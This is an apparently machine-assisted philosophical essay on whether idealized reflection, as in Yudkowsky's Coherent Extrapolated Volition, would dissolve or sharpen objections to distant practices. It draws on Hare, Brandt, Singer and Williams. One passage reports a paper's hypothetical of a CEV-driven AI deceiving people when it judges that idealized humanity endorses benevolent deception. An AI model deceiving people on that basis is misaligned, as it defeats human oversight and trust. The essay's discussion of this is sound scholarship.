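# Whether Idealized Reflection Would Dissolve or Intensify Objections to Others' Ways of Life

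## The question, and the kinds of objection it concerns

Many of people's opinions about how strangers live are moral objections, even when they will never meet those strangers and the customs don't affect them. Some of these objections come with a wish that somebody would stop the practice. Philosophers have long asked which of a person's judgments would survive idealized reflection, a hypothetical process in which she gains knowledge, time, reasoning ability and self-understanding, and then judges again. The question here is whether such reflection would remove these objections, strengthen them, or leave them standing but change what people want done about them. This question took on a new use when Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act on the wishes that people would share after roughly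 this sort of reflection.

Three invented cases, all set in distant communities with almost no outside contact, make the question easier to handle. In the first, an adult brother and sister live as a couple; both consent, they have no children, and nobody around them minds. In the second, crowds gather on feast days to watch animals fight, sometimes to the death. In the third, people hold a yearly rite in which they burn copies of a text that they made themselves. The text is holy to millions of outsiders but not to them. These practices affect no outsiders except those who hear of them and mind. The sibling relationship has no evident victim. The fights may have victims, if animals count. The burning has none, though it violates something that many people value.

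An outsider who wants any of these practices to end has a nosy preference, which is a preference about how other people live that does not depend on any effect on the person who holds it. A man who wants his neighbour to stop burning rubbish because the smoke makes him cough does not have one. Distress makes the distinction harder to draw, since news of the burnt text may well spoil a believer's week. One test is to offer him a pill that would make him forget the news. If the pill would satisfy him, he cared about his own peace of mind, but if he would refuse it and still want the practice to end, his preference is nosy. The word is not meant as a criticism, since someone who wants slavery abolished in a country she will never visit also has a nosy preference.

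That mixed character makes nosy preferences awkward for anyone who adds up preferences to reach a social decision. One response is to leave them out of the sum. Graham, in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, examines this response through the work of the philosophers Brian Barry and Ronald Dworkin and finds it hard to defend. He argues that the grounds for exclusion must include the consequences of acting on a preference, and that every other preference then shares some of what seems objectionable in nosy ones. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, makes finer distinctions, treating political and moral preferences separately from altruistic and antisocial ones. The same difficulty arises in AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) lists several problems with aligning an AI to the preferences that people reveal in their behaviour, including that people have preferences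 about the conduct of others and that some preferences are malicious. Idealized reflection is meant to filter preferences through the holder's own improved judgment, so that no outsider has to decide beforehand which ones to exclude.

### Where objections come from

What reflection would do to an objection probably depends on what produced it. Six sources matter for the three cases:

- Factual error. Someone may condemn the sibling couple because he believes that they are raising sick children, when they have none.
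- Disgust. Someone else knows all the facts and still finds the couple revolting.
- The sacred. For a believer, burning the text is a desecration, whoever owns the copy and however far away the fire is.
- Concern for victims. An objector to the fights may be thinking of the animals' pain and nothing else.
- Hatred of a group. The practice may be a pretext for hostility to the people who follow it.
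- The wish to see wrongdoers punished. It can outlast the practice itself: an objector may want the organizers of the fights to suffer even after the last fight is over.

Purity-based objections arise from disgust or a sense of the sacred and involve no identified victim, while victim-based objections arise from concern for victims. The contrast follows a distinction in cultural psychology. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) describes three codes that Richard Shweder found in the moral talk of different societies. The ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. The ethics of community concerns duty, role and respect for authority, and the ethics of divinity concerns purity, pollution and the degradation of one's spiritual nature. Objections to the sibling couple tend to belong to divinity, and objections to the animal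 fights to autonomy, if the objector extends it to animals. The burning is harder to place, because a believer may see it as pollution of something holy or as an insult to an authority that everyone owes respect.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who has decided to kill another man, Steve, and who says that Steve hurts people and somebody must stop him. In fact Fred simply hates Steve, and the rest is rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and if his hatred were reduced he would be horrified at his earlier self. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry that restates the 2004 proposal, gives a milder example. A person campaigns to outlaw green shoes, convinced that he does so out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his own emotions, he would find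 a good deal of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. His campaign is purely a nosy preference, and self-knowledge alone is enough to end it. But someone who both dislikes the community that holds the fights and pities the animals could lose all of the dislike and still object.

### Objecting and interfering

Objecting to a practice means judging it wrong or bad, while interfering means acting, or having an AI act, to stop or change it against the will of those who follow it. Ordinary people's answers show how much the two can differ. Haidt and colleagues interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and in the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre about acts that the researchers had designed to be offensive but harmless. Their questions about each act included whether it was wrong, whether the person should be "stopped or punished in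 any way", and whether a foreign country where it was common had a bad custom.

In one story, a brother and sister kiss passionately in a hiding place. Of the adults, 64% would have had them stopped or punished, while 45% condemned it as a custom in a foreign country. The gap was much wider among university students in Philadelphia, at 57% and 17%. The pattern was reversed for a story about a son who breaks a deathbed promise to visit his mother's grave. Of the adults, 20% would have had him stopped or punished, but 42% thought the custom was bad wherever it was found. The two figures were nearly equal, at 34% and 35%, for a story about a woman who cuts up her old national flag to clean her bathroom.

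These numbers fit the cases only loosely. The kissing story leaves out the siblings' ages, and most adults saw some possible harm in it, to the siblings or to parents who might find out. Nobody in the study had to say whether outsiders should go abroad and end the custom, which is what interference would mean for a remote community. The answers do establish that the same people can respond differently to questions about punishment and wrongness, and that the difference runs in both directions. Reflection could therefore change one attitude without changing the other. A person who begins by objecting to a practice and wanting it stopped could reach any of four results.

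| | Interference refused | Interference endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Objection kept | She thinks the practice wrong and leaves it alone | She thinks the practice wrong and wants it stopped |
| Objection lost | She sees nothing wrong and leaves it alone | She sees nothing wrong but wants it stopped for another reason |

People do enforce rules they regard as mere convention, so the bottom right cell is less odd than it looks. Of the adults Haidt and colleagues interviewed about a boy who comes to school without the required uniform, 60% would have had him stopped or punished, but only 17% thought that a country with different habits had a bad custom. An outsider might likewise come to see nothing wrong with burning the text and still support a ban to prevent a riot somewhere else.

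Both cells on the left could be called "more tolerant", which causes much confusion. A woman who once wanted the sibling couple separated, and no longer does, may have stopped seeing anything wrong in their relationship. Or she may think it as wrong as ever but have found a reason not to interfere. Only the second is toleration in the strict sense of refraining, for a reason one accepts, from interfering with a practice one objects to. Her answer to a survey that asks only whether the couple should be allowed to live together would be the same in both cases.

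For an AI that carries out people's wishes, the column determines what happens to the community. The row still matters, because an objection that remains can lead someone to want to interfere again when circumstances change. Suppose the woman leaves the couple alone only because interfering would take too much effort or end in violence. A superintelligence could interfere with little effort and no violence, so she would no longer have that reason to leave them alone.

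### Idealized reflection and CEV

The idea that the right answer is the one people would give under better conditions is much older than AI. According to Prinz's *Is Morality Innate?* (2007), the British moralists held that an action is right if we would feel approbation towards those who do it under idealized conditions, and wrong if we would feel disapprobation. Philosophers in the 1980s and 1990s made the idea more exact in what they call ideal-adviser theories. Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and fully rational version of her would want her actual self to want. The idealized self acts as an adviser because the two selves may need different things. Someone who knew everything about medicine would not need a doctor, but would advise his ignorant self to see one. Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gave a similar account of reasons for action,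 in which a person has reason to do what her fully rational self would want her to do in her actual circumstances. Smith added that fully rational people would converge in what they want. Railton's adviser mostly tells one person how to live, but convergence matters a great deal when millions of advisers tell their actual selves what to want for other people, such as the sibling couple.

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred chooses between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolated volition extends this idea to what a person would want after idealized reflection. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies it to humankind, under conditions stated in four phrases.

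"Knew more" covers cases like the diamond. With more knowledge, the man who believes that the sibling couple has sick children would find out he is wrong, and everyone who objects to the fights would learn how much the animals suffer, which could end their objections or deepen them.

"Thought faster" means both more time to think and better thinking. Yudkowsky's example is a man who wants to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana, and who would see a simpler way with another week of thought. An objector with an extra week might notice that he defends the mockery of other people's holy books at home while condemning the burning of his own abroad.

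The condition "were more the people we wished we were" takes into account people's wishes about their own wishes. It removes Fred's plan to kill Steve, because Fred wants to become someone who hates nobody. Its effect on disgust is harder to predict. A man who regards his revulsion at the sibling couple as a weakness would have it reduced, but one who values it as a moral sense would keep it, and might wish it stronger.

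"Had grown up farther together" requires the AI to model how people would go on influencing one another, rather than extrapolate each person as though she made her decisions alone. Yudkowsky wanted this clause to capture the social forces that make people nicer, and he allowed the process to leave out influences that people would judge not worth extrapolating. Long contact could make the distant community less strange to its critics, but it could also help the critics organize.

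Arbital later stated the core of this more plainly as extrapolating a single person in three directions: more true beliefs, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some gain in self-control.

Three quantities describe how well or badly an extrapolation goes. Yudkowsky called them ad hoc and expected to replace them:

- Spread is unpredictability: the extrapolated person might end up wanting any of several things.
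- Muddle is self-contradiction, as in someone who would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he did not.
- Distance, or extrapolation distance, is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. At short distance she would agree as soon as she heard it, at medium distance only after long education and argument, and at long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

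Fred's change of heart about Steve is a medium-distance volition. Extrapolation distance is unrelated to how remote the communities in the three cases are.

The word "coherent" is a restriction on what the AI may act on, not a prediction that people will agree. Yudkowsky explains, in a remark quoted in the CEV entry on the discussion site LessWrong, that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of an extrapolated volition. The paper also sets rules for how much agreement an intervention needs, requiring less to prevent something than to bring it about.

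Those rules are the part of the 2004 essay that went out of date. Two days after writing it, Yudkowsky added a note saying that it was already obsolete. He had confused two purposes for CEV. One was to serve as an initial dynamic, the first process the AI runs, which would find out what humanity would want to replace it with. The other was to serve as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement that people might inhabit. Rules about the balance of agreement suit a place to live, but in an initial dynamic they could make the programmers' first guesses very hard to replace, since removing a rule of compromise would itself take a compromise. He therefore demoted the rules to auxiliary ones and kept the extrapolation. On the corrected view, wishes about the sibling couple or the burnt text would count first in choosing a successor system, and only afterwards, if at all, in the rules that such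 communities live under.

### Why the answer matters

Nobody can carry out CEV today, and Arbital calls it far too challenging as a target for any project's first powerful AI. But a similar idea appears in the document Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the character it hopes its Claude models will have. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, Anthropic wants Claude to be good by that standard. If there is none, but a privileged "basin of consensus" would emerge from the endorsed growth and extrapolation of humanity's moral traditions, it wants Claude to be good by that consensus. If there is neither, it wants Claude to be good by the ideals in the document, as people committed to them would refine them. For now Anthropic asks Claude to defer heavily to its guidance, so this hope concerns a later stage, when it would matter what the consensus is on sibling couples,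 animal fighting and book burning.

A complaint about CEV shows how much the answer could matter. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", because the only criterion of correctness is what idealized humanity would want. It gives the example of an AI running CEV that would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception. Similarly, if people on reflection firmly agreed that they wanted the couple separated, an AI faithful to that wish would have no independent rule against interfering.

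*Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a shared endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) questions whether CEV is a useful frame at all, arguing that groups with very different moralities can live together despite their differences. Living apart does not always end objections, though. The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* describes a patchwork of communities in which small minorities get their own bubble, and acknowledges that a person inside one bubble may still have preferences about the whole. The three communities are about as separate as communities can be, and outsiders still object to them.

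The sibling couple has reason to fear that a thoughtful and well-informed humanity would still want to stop them, while anyone who thinks the fighting animals are victims has reason to fear that it would choose not to interfere. Joe Carlsmith has described a drift in discussions of AI risk towards distrusting more and more agents, including other humans, to steer the universe by the values they would hold on reflection. How far such distrust is fair depends partly on what reflection does to nosy preferences. There are four main positions on this. Some people expect reflection to dissolve most objections, because the objections rest on mistakes, hatred or disgust that their holders would disown. Others expect it to intensify objections, because people who know more and care about more beings will find wrongs in practices that now look normal. A third group thinks that people would still object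 but would refuse to interfere, having found good reasons to let others live as they choose. A fourth group thinks there is no single answer, because the result depends on the values people start with and on how the idealization proceeds.

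## The view that reflection would dissolve most objections

People who expect reflection to dissolve most objections think that the objections are badly founded, and that their holders would drop them after a good look at the foundations. The parts of this case come from authors who were mostly working on other problems, such as what it is rational to want or what the word "ought" means. Put together, they make the following argument:

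1. Most objections to how strangers live rest on a false belief, on an emotion that the objector disowns or would disown if he saw it clearly, or on a failure to imagine the other life from the inside.
2. Idealized reflection corrects false beliefs, weakens disowned emotions and supplies the missing imagination.
3. An objection disappears when it loses everything it rested on.
4. So idealized reflection would remove most objections to how strangers live.

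The third premise, which looks trivial, makes the first one more demanding. An objection can have several supports, so removing one may change nothing. The argument therefore succeeds only if most objections have no support other than the three faults.

### False beliefs

The man who wrongly thinks that the sibling couple has sick children is the easy case. He has made the same kind of mistake as Fred with the two boxes. Yudkowsky points out that such corrections are so small that people hardly notice they are extrapolating, and simply say that Fred wants box B. It seems just as natural to say that the man objects only to a couple he has imagined and has nothing against the real one.

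Some errors concern what interference would achieve. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family, but who would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations over time. He would no longer want to punish the Capulets, but he might still object to what they did as strongly as before.

Beliefs about contagion and divine punishment matter for this argument only when they are about harm inside the community. Suppose a woman wants the text-burning stopped because she thinks the habit will spread to her own town, or because she expects a god to punish the whole world with drought. Her preference depends on an effect on herself, so it isn't nosy, and correcting her belief would remove a fear. If she instead thinks the god will punish only the people who burn the text, and she wants to save them, her preference is both nosy and kind, and it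 could disappear if she lost that belief.

Whether she is mistaken depends on whether such a god exists. If one does, knowing more would give her a better reason to object. The first mechanism therefore leads to tolerance only if the facts support it, and a believer has no reason to assume in advance that they do.

It is also unclear whether the belief or the objection came first. Most of the adults whom Haidt and colleagues interviewed saw some possible harm even in the story of the kissing siblings. If someone supposes a harm to explain a reaction he already has, he will still have the reaction when the harm turns out to be imaginary, as some people do in experiments on disgust.

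### Emotions that their holders disown

The standard example of an emotion that its holder disowns is the hatred behind Fred's plan to kill Steve, described by Yudkowsky. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would deepen over the years, even after he learned that such beings are a myth. Yudkowsky adds that if people routinely modified their own minds, Fred's later regret would seem as ordinary as his regret at opening the wrong box.

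The example depends on both Fred's belief and his wish. Suppose Fred thought hatred a good reason to kill and had no wish to lose it. His plan would still come from hatred, and a less hateful Fred would still drop it. But Fred would have no reason of his own to prefer the less hateful Fred's judgment. An objection isn't discredited just because an emotion caused it, since pity causes objections too.

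Unlike Fred, the man who campaigns against green shoes doesn't know about his bitterness until he reads the printout. The printout changes his mind only because he doesn't consider bitterness a good basis for a law. Another campaigner who was convinced that people who wear green shoes deserved his bitterness could read the same printout and keep campaigning.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the moral philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test of desires that doesn't depend on what people think of their own emotions. He called it cognitive psychotherapy. As Velleman describes it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), a person repeatedly and vividly represents to himself all the information that could affect a desire, drawn from the propositions accepted by the science of his day, other facts supported by public evidence, and the principles of logic. Brandt called this value-free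 reflection because it confronts desires with facts and logic rather than anyone's view of what is worth wanting. A desire is rational if it would survive the process, and irrational otherwise.

A woman who recoils from the sibling couple might use this method by repeatedly reminding herself that both are adults, that both chose the relationship, and that nobody has been harmed. If her wish to see them separated faded, Brandt would count that wish as irrational. The test is attractive because it requires more than agreeing that the facts are true. Many people know such facts but have never let them affect how they feel.

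But the test can also work against the couple. What they do in bed is one of the facts too, and a woman who pictured it repeatedly and vividly might recoil more than before. Brandt answered a related worry by saying that a desire is irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it", a reply Adrian Piper quotes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Piper responds that "would actually" is no firmer than "would conceivably", since both describe something that hasn't happened. So anyone who claims that a particular objection would fail Brandt's test is making a prediction, usually with little evidence.

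In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of the same book, Piper also criticizes Brandt's argument that people who had gone through cognitive psychotherapy would choose to live under a broadly utilitarian moral code. According to Piper, that choice depends mainly on how benevolent they were before the therapy. The same may be true of objections to distant communities. If so, when two people contemplate the same facts about the siblings equally vividly, the one who was more benevolent beforehand would be more likely to leave them alone.

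Yudkowsky also warns against using this kind of reasoning on other people in everyday life. He says a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because human guesses are unreliable and people are too fond of running others' lives in the name of helping them. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Many people may be such that they would drop their objections if they understood themselves, but someone who tells them so is rarely in a position to know.

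### Condemnation as a product of social pressure

Some condemnation comes less from the objector's own emotions than from other people's demands. A young man in a strict town may denounce the sibling couple because anyone who stays silent comes under suspicion, and after some years he may come to mean it. Proponents of this view argue that, on reflection, most people would want to discount attitudes they had acquired under threat, much as they would discount an extorted promise. They add that communities put the most pressure on people to renounce things they want, so louder condemnation may reveal less about what people would want if left alone.

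The obvious reply is that social pressure can also teach. A child's wish to eat a whole bag of sweets may owe nothing to social pressure, yet as an adult she may be glad that someone stopped her. The Amish, Christian communities that restrict their members' dress, technology and sexual conduct, are a stronger example. People become full members only when they are old enough to choose baptism, and those who dislike the rules can leave. Members who stay seem to endorse the restrictions, although leaving can mean losing much of their family life, so staying is imperfect evidence of endorsement.

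The argument faces a difficulty because nobody grows up without pressure. To say what someone would want without it, one has to decide which influences count as pressure and which as education, and this choice can determine the answer. If a woman thinks her church bullied her into condemning the burning of the text, she may stop condemning it after reflection. If she thinks the church taught her to see something real, she will be grateful and go on condemning it. Yudkowsky's proposal gives her own view some authority, since it would leave out social influences that people judge not worth extrapolating.

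The Amish example gives some reason to think that standards a community instils can survive reflection. But the Amish mostly apply those standards to their own lives, and they don't generally ask their neighbours to give up cars. The example therefore doesn't show that a wish to impose such standards on strangers would also survive, and reflection could remove it.

### Imagining the other life

R. M. Hare, a British moral philosopher, thought that the meaning of the word "ought" obliges people to put themselves in each other's place. On his account, moral judgments have two logical features. They are prescriptive, which means someone who sincerely says that a thing ought to happen is calling for it to happen. They are also universalizable, which means anyone who judges one situation is committed to judging every relevantly similar one the same way, whoever is in it.

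The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes the example Hare used in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) to show how this works. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can simply decide to imprison A. But if he says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle that applies to all creditors in his situation, which implies that C should imprison him. He is unlikely to accept that. The argument works without C, because a B without debts would still have to agree to go to prison if he were ever in A's situation.

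Besides logic, the method requires knowledge of what everyone affected wants and enough imagination to occupy each of their positions in turn, according to *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism* (Coetzee, 1992). Idealized reflection would provide both. An outsider who says that somebody ought to separate the siblings would have to agree to lose the person he loved if he were in their position and loved her as they love each other. Many people who condemn such couples have probably never tried to imagine this, and experiments in which conversation reduced prejudice suggest that trying can make a difference.

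Hare saw that some people could reflect in this way and not change their minds. He called them fanatics, meaning people so committed to an impersonal ideal that they will disregard their own interests for its sake. A fanatic who thinks that debtors deserve a hard time will accept prison for himself if he falls into debt. Hare's most famous example is a Nazi who sincerely says that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. In 1963 Hare allowed that such a person could escape his argument. *Can Fanaticism Be Distinguished from Moral Idealism?* (1977) traces the escape to Hare's strict separation of interests from ideals. The logic of "ought" governs interests, but in matters of ideals a person ought to do whatever accords with her ideal, so logic does not stop anyone from becoming a fanatic.

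Nazis this consistent may be rare, but milder fanatics are common among people with purity-based objections. A believer can easily say, "If I ever burned the holy text, I hope someone would stop me." She is picturing herself doing something she abhors, with the reverence she has now. Hare asks her instead to imagine being one of the people who burn the text, who made the copy themselves and care a good deal about the yearly rite.

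His later reply to the fanatic, which he set out in 1972 and developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981), depends on this second way of imagining. It runs roughly as follows:

- To suppose that I am another person is already to give weight to her preferences as if they were my own. Coetzee notes that by 1981 Hare treated this as part of what it means to know her preferences at all.
- Since I could occupy any position, I must give every affected person's preferences the same consideration, adjusting only for how strong and how widespread they are.
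- An ideal is a preference about how everyone should live. It gets weight for its strength and for the number of people who share it, and gets no extra weight for being an ideal.
- A fanatic who lets his ideal override stronger or more widespread preferences is therefore favouring himself, which moral thinking rules out.

Hare admitted that an ideal might be intense enough to outweigh everything against it, but he thought this improbable. A fanatic has more likely failed to give his own interests, actual or imagined, their proper weight.

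The reply doesn't show that objections would dissolve, and its first step is doubtful. I can know exactly how much somebody wants a thing without coming to want it. Coetzee argues that the motives Hare asks a person to treat as his own are not properly states of him, and that this leaves a motivational gap in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, more modestly, that imagining what it was like to be Napoleon may be enough to leave someone ambivalent about the outcome of Waterloo. A believer who imagined the burning from inside might well end up ambivalent too, which is a real change but much less than losing her objection.

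The second and third steps lead to a worse problem when the preferences are nosy, meaning that they concern lives that don't touch one's own, such as the neighbours' sexual or dietary habits. Suppose that each sibling wants to stay with the other at a strength of 100, and that each outsider who objects wants them apart at a strength of 1. The couple wins by 200 to 150 against 150 outsiders, but loses by a million to 200 against a million. If the outsiders' preferences don't count, the couple wins by 200 to nothing however many people object. The result therefore depends on whether to count such preferences. Hare left this as "unfinished business" in *Moral Thinking*, but he inclined towards giving weight to all preferences. On that view, impartial reflection could lead the majority to conclude that they should separate the couple.

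Remote objections are hard to measure. According to the encyclopedia, a preference its holder can do nothing about may feel strong and still be sentimental, meaning warmly felt but insincere. Discounting objections for that reason removes only the insincere ones, and the rest could still add up to a lot.

Other writers have tried to defend part of Hare's argument or explained why it falls short. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, identifies an important problem in it and defends a restricted version that does not reach utilitarian conclusions by itself. Hare's son John, also a philosopher, thinks his father could never fit ideals into his theory. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.3.3, "Ideals"*, a summary of John Hare's discussion, gives a gentler example of an ideal than the Nazi's: people want those they love to stay virtuous when life makes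 that difficult. A mother's wish that her grown son stay honest is not a mistake that more imagination would correct.

Even if every step of the reply succeeded, it would constrain only what the fanatic could say *ought* to happen. By Hare's own account, he can avoid this constraint by declining to make moral judgments. He can stop saying that the siblings ought to separate and still want them to. If he accepted the argument, he would agree that other people's preferences outweigh his ideal, but he could keep the ideal and still think the relationship degrading.

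### The argument applied to the three cases

The sibling couple is the best case for the view. False beliefs about children or coercion probably account for some of the hostility, outsiders can imagine the couple's attachment, and many people feel uneasy about condemning others out of disgust alone. An objector who is misinformed, hasn't imagined the couple's life and relies on disgust might drop the objection after a few hours of honest thought. This argument wouldn't persuade someone who knows the facts, has imagined that life and regards his disgust as moral perception.

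The argument applies to only some of the people who object to the animal fights. It could remove the objection of someone who mainly despises the kind of people who attend. But for someone moved by the animals' pain, the relevant facts are largely about that pain, and imagining the practice from inside means imagining what the animal experiences as well as what the crowd does. She objects on behalf of a victim, she probably approves of her pity, and the argument gives her no reason to abandon it.

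The burning of the text is the hardest case for the first premise. A believer may know that the people burning the copies own them and mean no insult, and that nobody gets hurt. She reveres the text, is glad that she does, and hopes to revere it more as she grows older. This hope has the same form as Fred's hope to be free of hatred, but it supports her objection. A printout of her emotions would show reverence, and she would approve of it. If her desire to see the burning stopped survived vivid exposure to the facts, it would be rational by Brandt's test. CEV would not filter it out either, because Yudkowsky has the AI ask whether a person wants a desire included in her volition before it asks what that volition is, and she would say yes.

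Her faith may rest on a false belief, in which case knowing more could undo it, but proponents of the argument cannot simply assume that it does. People who aren't religious can also have objections of this kind. An atheist may feel that people should not have sex with their siblings or put their dead out with the rubbish, even if nobody minds, and may be content to feel that way. He has made no factual error that reflection could correct.

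Hare seems to have recognized this limit before he developed his theory. He had spent part of the Second World War as a prisoner of the Japanese, working on the railway from Siam to Burma. In an unpublished paper of 1949–50, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he imagines himself as an interpreter trying to persuade a camp commander not to send sick men to work on the line. He would get the commander to see, as concretely as possible, what each choice would bring about. "And when I have done all this," he wrote, "I can only leave him to choose."

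Whether the word "most" in the first premise is accurate depends on a factual question, namely how many objectors are like the believer and the atheist and how many are like the man with his imaginary sick children.

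## The view that reflection would sharpen objections

The man who drops his objection after learning that the sibling couple has no sick children has lost it by learning something. People also gain objections in this way. A woman who has never thought about where her eggs come from may visit a battery farm and come home unable to eat them. Some people expect reflection to have this effect on a large scale, since most of us know little about how strangers live and have thought about it even less. Their case goes like this:

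1. Reflection widens a person's moral circle, the set of beings whose interests she counts morally.
2. It removes ignorance and remoteness as excuses for ignoring what happens to those beings.
3. It makes her apply her principles consistently, so she condemns far away what she condemns at home.
4. Some practices that people now ignore do serious harm to beings inside the wider circle.
5. So after reflection, people would see serious wrongs in practices that they now ignore.

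Someone can accept this conclusion and still expect reflection to dissolve many present objections. She might lose every objection based on disgust or spite, yet end up with more objections than before, based on concern for victims. The conclusion also leaves open whether she would want anyone to interfere with the ways of life she objects to.

### How reasoning could widen concern

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, defends the first and third premises together. He starts with a small group whose members have to justify their conduct to one another, and argues that even a self-serving justification has to take an impartial form. If a woman takes nuts that others gathered but lets nobody take hers, they will ask why the two cases differ, and "because it benefits me" will persuade no one. She might answer that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a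 bigger share. But then she must give as much to anyone who fights as well, and accept less when her skill declines.

Once someone accepts that her interests don't count for more just because they are hers, she can ask why her society's interests should count for more than another's. If the only answer is that it is her society, she has already rejected that kind of answer. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator that people may step onto meaning to go a few metres, then find hard to leave before the end. He applies the same test to species and stops at sentience, the capacity to feel, because imagining oneself in the position of a tree or a mountain "yields a perfect blank", which leaves nothing to take into account.

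His historical examples show that concern widened unevenly. Plato urged Greeks at war not to enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, but he thought they could do both to non-Greeks. In 1790 revolutionary France abolished a law that stopped foreigners from inheriting property. Napoleon's code soon limited the reform to citizens of countries that gave the French the same right, and France removed that limit only in 1819.

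Consistency alone doesn't explain why concern should widen. A man who condemns animal fights abroad and eats factory-farmed meat at home can become consistent by giving up either the meat or the objection. Gunnar Myrdal's 1944 study of race in America gives Singer a reason to expect people to choose the wider principle. Myrdal noticed that people who argue in public keep appealing to principles about all human beings, because every group shares and respects them. Prejudices about particular groups are harder to defend publicly. This mechanism is plausible, but Myrdal was describing public argument in one country. Someone who reflected alone might find it easier to keep her exceptions.

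Singer also mentions the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who found that people moving beyond the conventions of their society often go through a period of relativism. The students he studied all eventually came to think morality has some rational basis. Other psychologists have disputed Kohlberg's account of moral development, but if he was right about this, someone who had reflected a little might look more tolerant than someone who had reflected a lot.

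People can also accept a conclusion without caring about it. Singer takes seriously David Hume's claim that reason can only direct desires people already have, and he grants that almost nobody gives strangers' interests as much weight as their own family's. This matters because extrapolated volition is about what people would want. A person could agree that a distant animal's pain counts as much as her dog's and still not mind it much. Yudkowsky's condition that people be "more the people we wished we were" would make people care more if they wish they did, but not if they are content with how much they care now.

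### Remoteness as an excuse

By 1971, civil war, a cyclone and constant poverty had made at least nine million people in East Bengal destitute refugees. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries had a duty to help them. His principle was that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, a man who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even though it will muddy his clothes. Singer thought it made no moral difference whether the child was a neighbour's, ten yards away, or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name he would never know.

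Singer allowed that distance may once have been a fair excuse for not helping, because people knew less about what distant strangers needed and had more trouble getting it to them. Fast communication and transport, and relief workers on the spot, had largely removed that excuse. On this account, distance mattered only because it tended to bring ignorance and powerlessness. More than thirty years later, Singer (2004) wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance as such, though he still allowed that distance can make a helper less certain of doing any good.

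Singer was writing about famine relief, and objecting to a practice isn't the same as sending money. But if it is bad for an animal to bleed to death in the next street, it is just as bad in a village that no outsider visits, and a person who minds only the first has to explain why. The principle also requires anyone who could stop the fights at little sacrifice to do so, and a superintelligence could stop them very easily. However, Singer counts "doing something that is wrong in itself" as one of the sacrifices that can excuse us, so someone who thinks it wrong in itself to override a community's choices could accept the whole principle and still leave the fights alone.

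### Williams on real and notional confrontations

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), thought that some kinds of distance limit moral judgment. He distinguished real confrontations between outlooks from notional ones. A confrontation is real for a group if each outlook is a real option for them, meaning that they already live by it or could adopt it in their actual circumstances without large-scale self-deception or losing their hold on reality. It is notional if they know about both outlooks but at least one is not a real option. For example, nobody today can live as a Bronze Age chief or a medieval samurai.

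Williams's "relativism of distance" is the view that words like "right" and "wrong" are properly used only in real confrontations. A modern person can try to understand the samurai's outlook, but on this view she has no reason to judge it. Williams contrasts this with science, where we can still say an abandoned theory was false.

Williams did not think that everyone should therefore tolerate everyone else, an inference he called seriously confused. If people whose culture has no human sacrifice meet people who practise it, their horror doesn't show that they have misunderstood the ritual, because seeing someone deliberately kill a captive is enough to horrify them. The suspension of judgment applies to whole ways of life, not to single practices. Even for past societies, Williams suspected that justice might be an exception, partly because modern ideas of justice descend from theirs.

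Williams first argued for this kind of relativism in 1974. The lecture *A Humanistic Discipline* (2020) finds that he hardly changed the argument afterwards, and calls it "seriously compressed in the wrong place". His disagreement with Singer is about more than distance, though. *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom* traces his relativism to a conviction that universal rationality leaves much of how one should live undecided. Singer thinks that people who reason well will move towards equal concern for every sentient being, whatever group they start in. If Williams is right, two people could both reason faultlessly and only one of them reach that equal concern.

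Williams also denied that it is irrational to feel more bound to someone starving nearby than to someone starving far away. He thought an emergency in front of us creates an obligation because it is immediate to us. But he agreed that people should care more than they do about suffering elsewhere, and thought they had to work out what should count as immediate in the modern world.

By Williams's own account, the relativism of distance does not protect the three remote communities, even though few outsiders could take up their ways of life. He wrote that relativism about merely spatial distance has no application today, because all confrontations between cultures must now be real. A powerful AI would strengthen his point. He cared most about whether a disagreement forces people to settle how one side or the other will live. If a superintelligence could reshape any community on Earth, with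 only past ones out of reach, people would face that question about every existing community, and leaving one alone would be one way of answering it.

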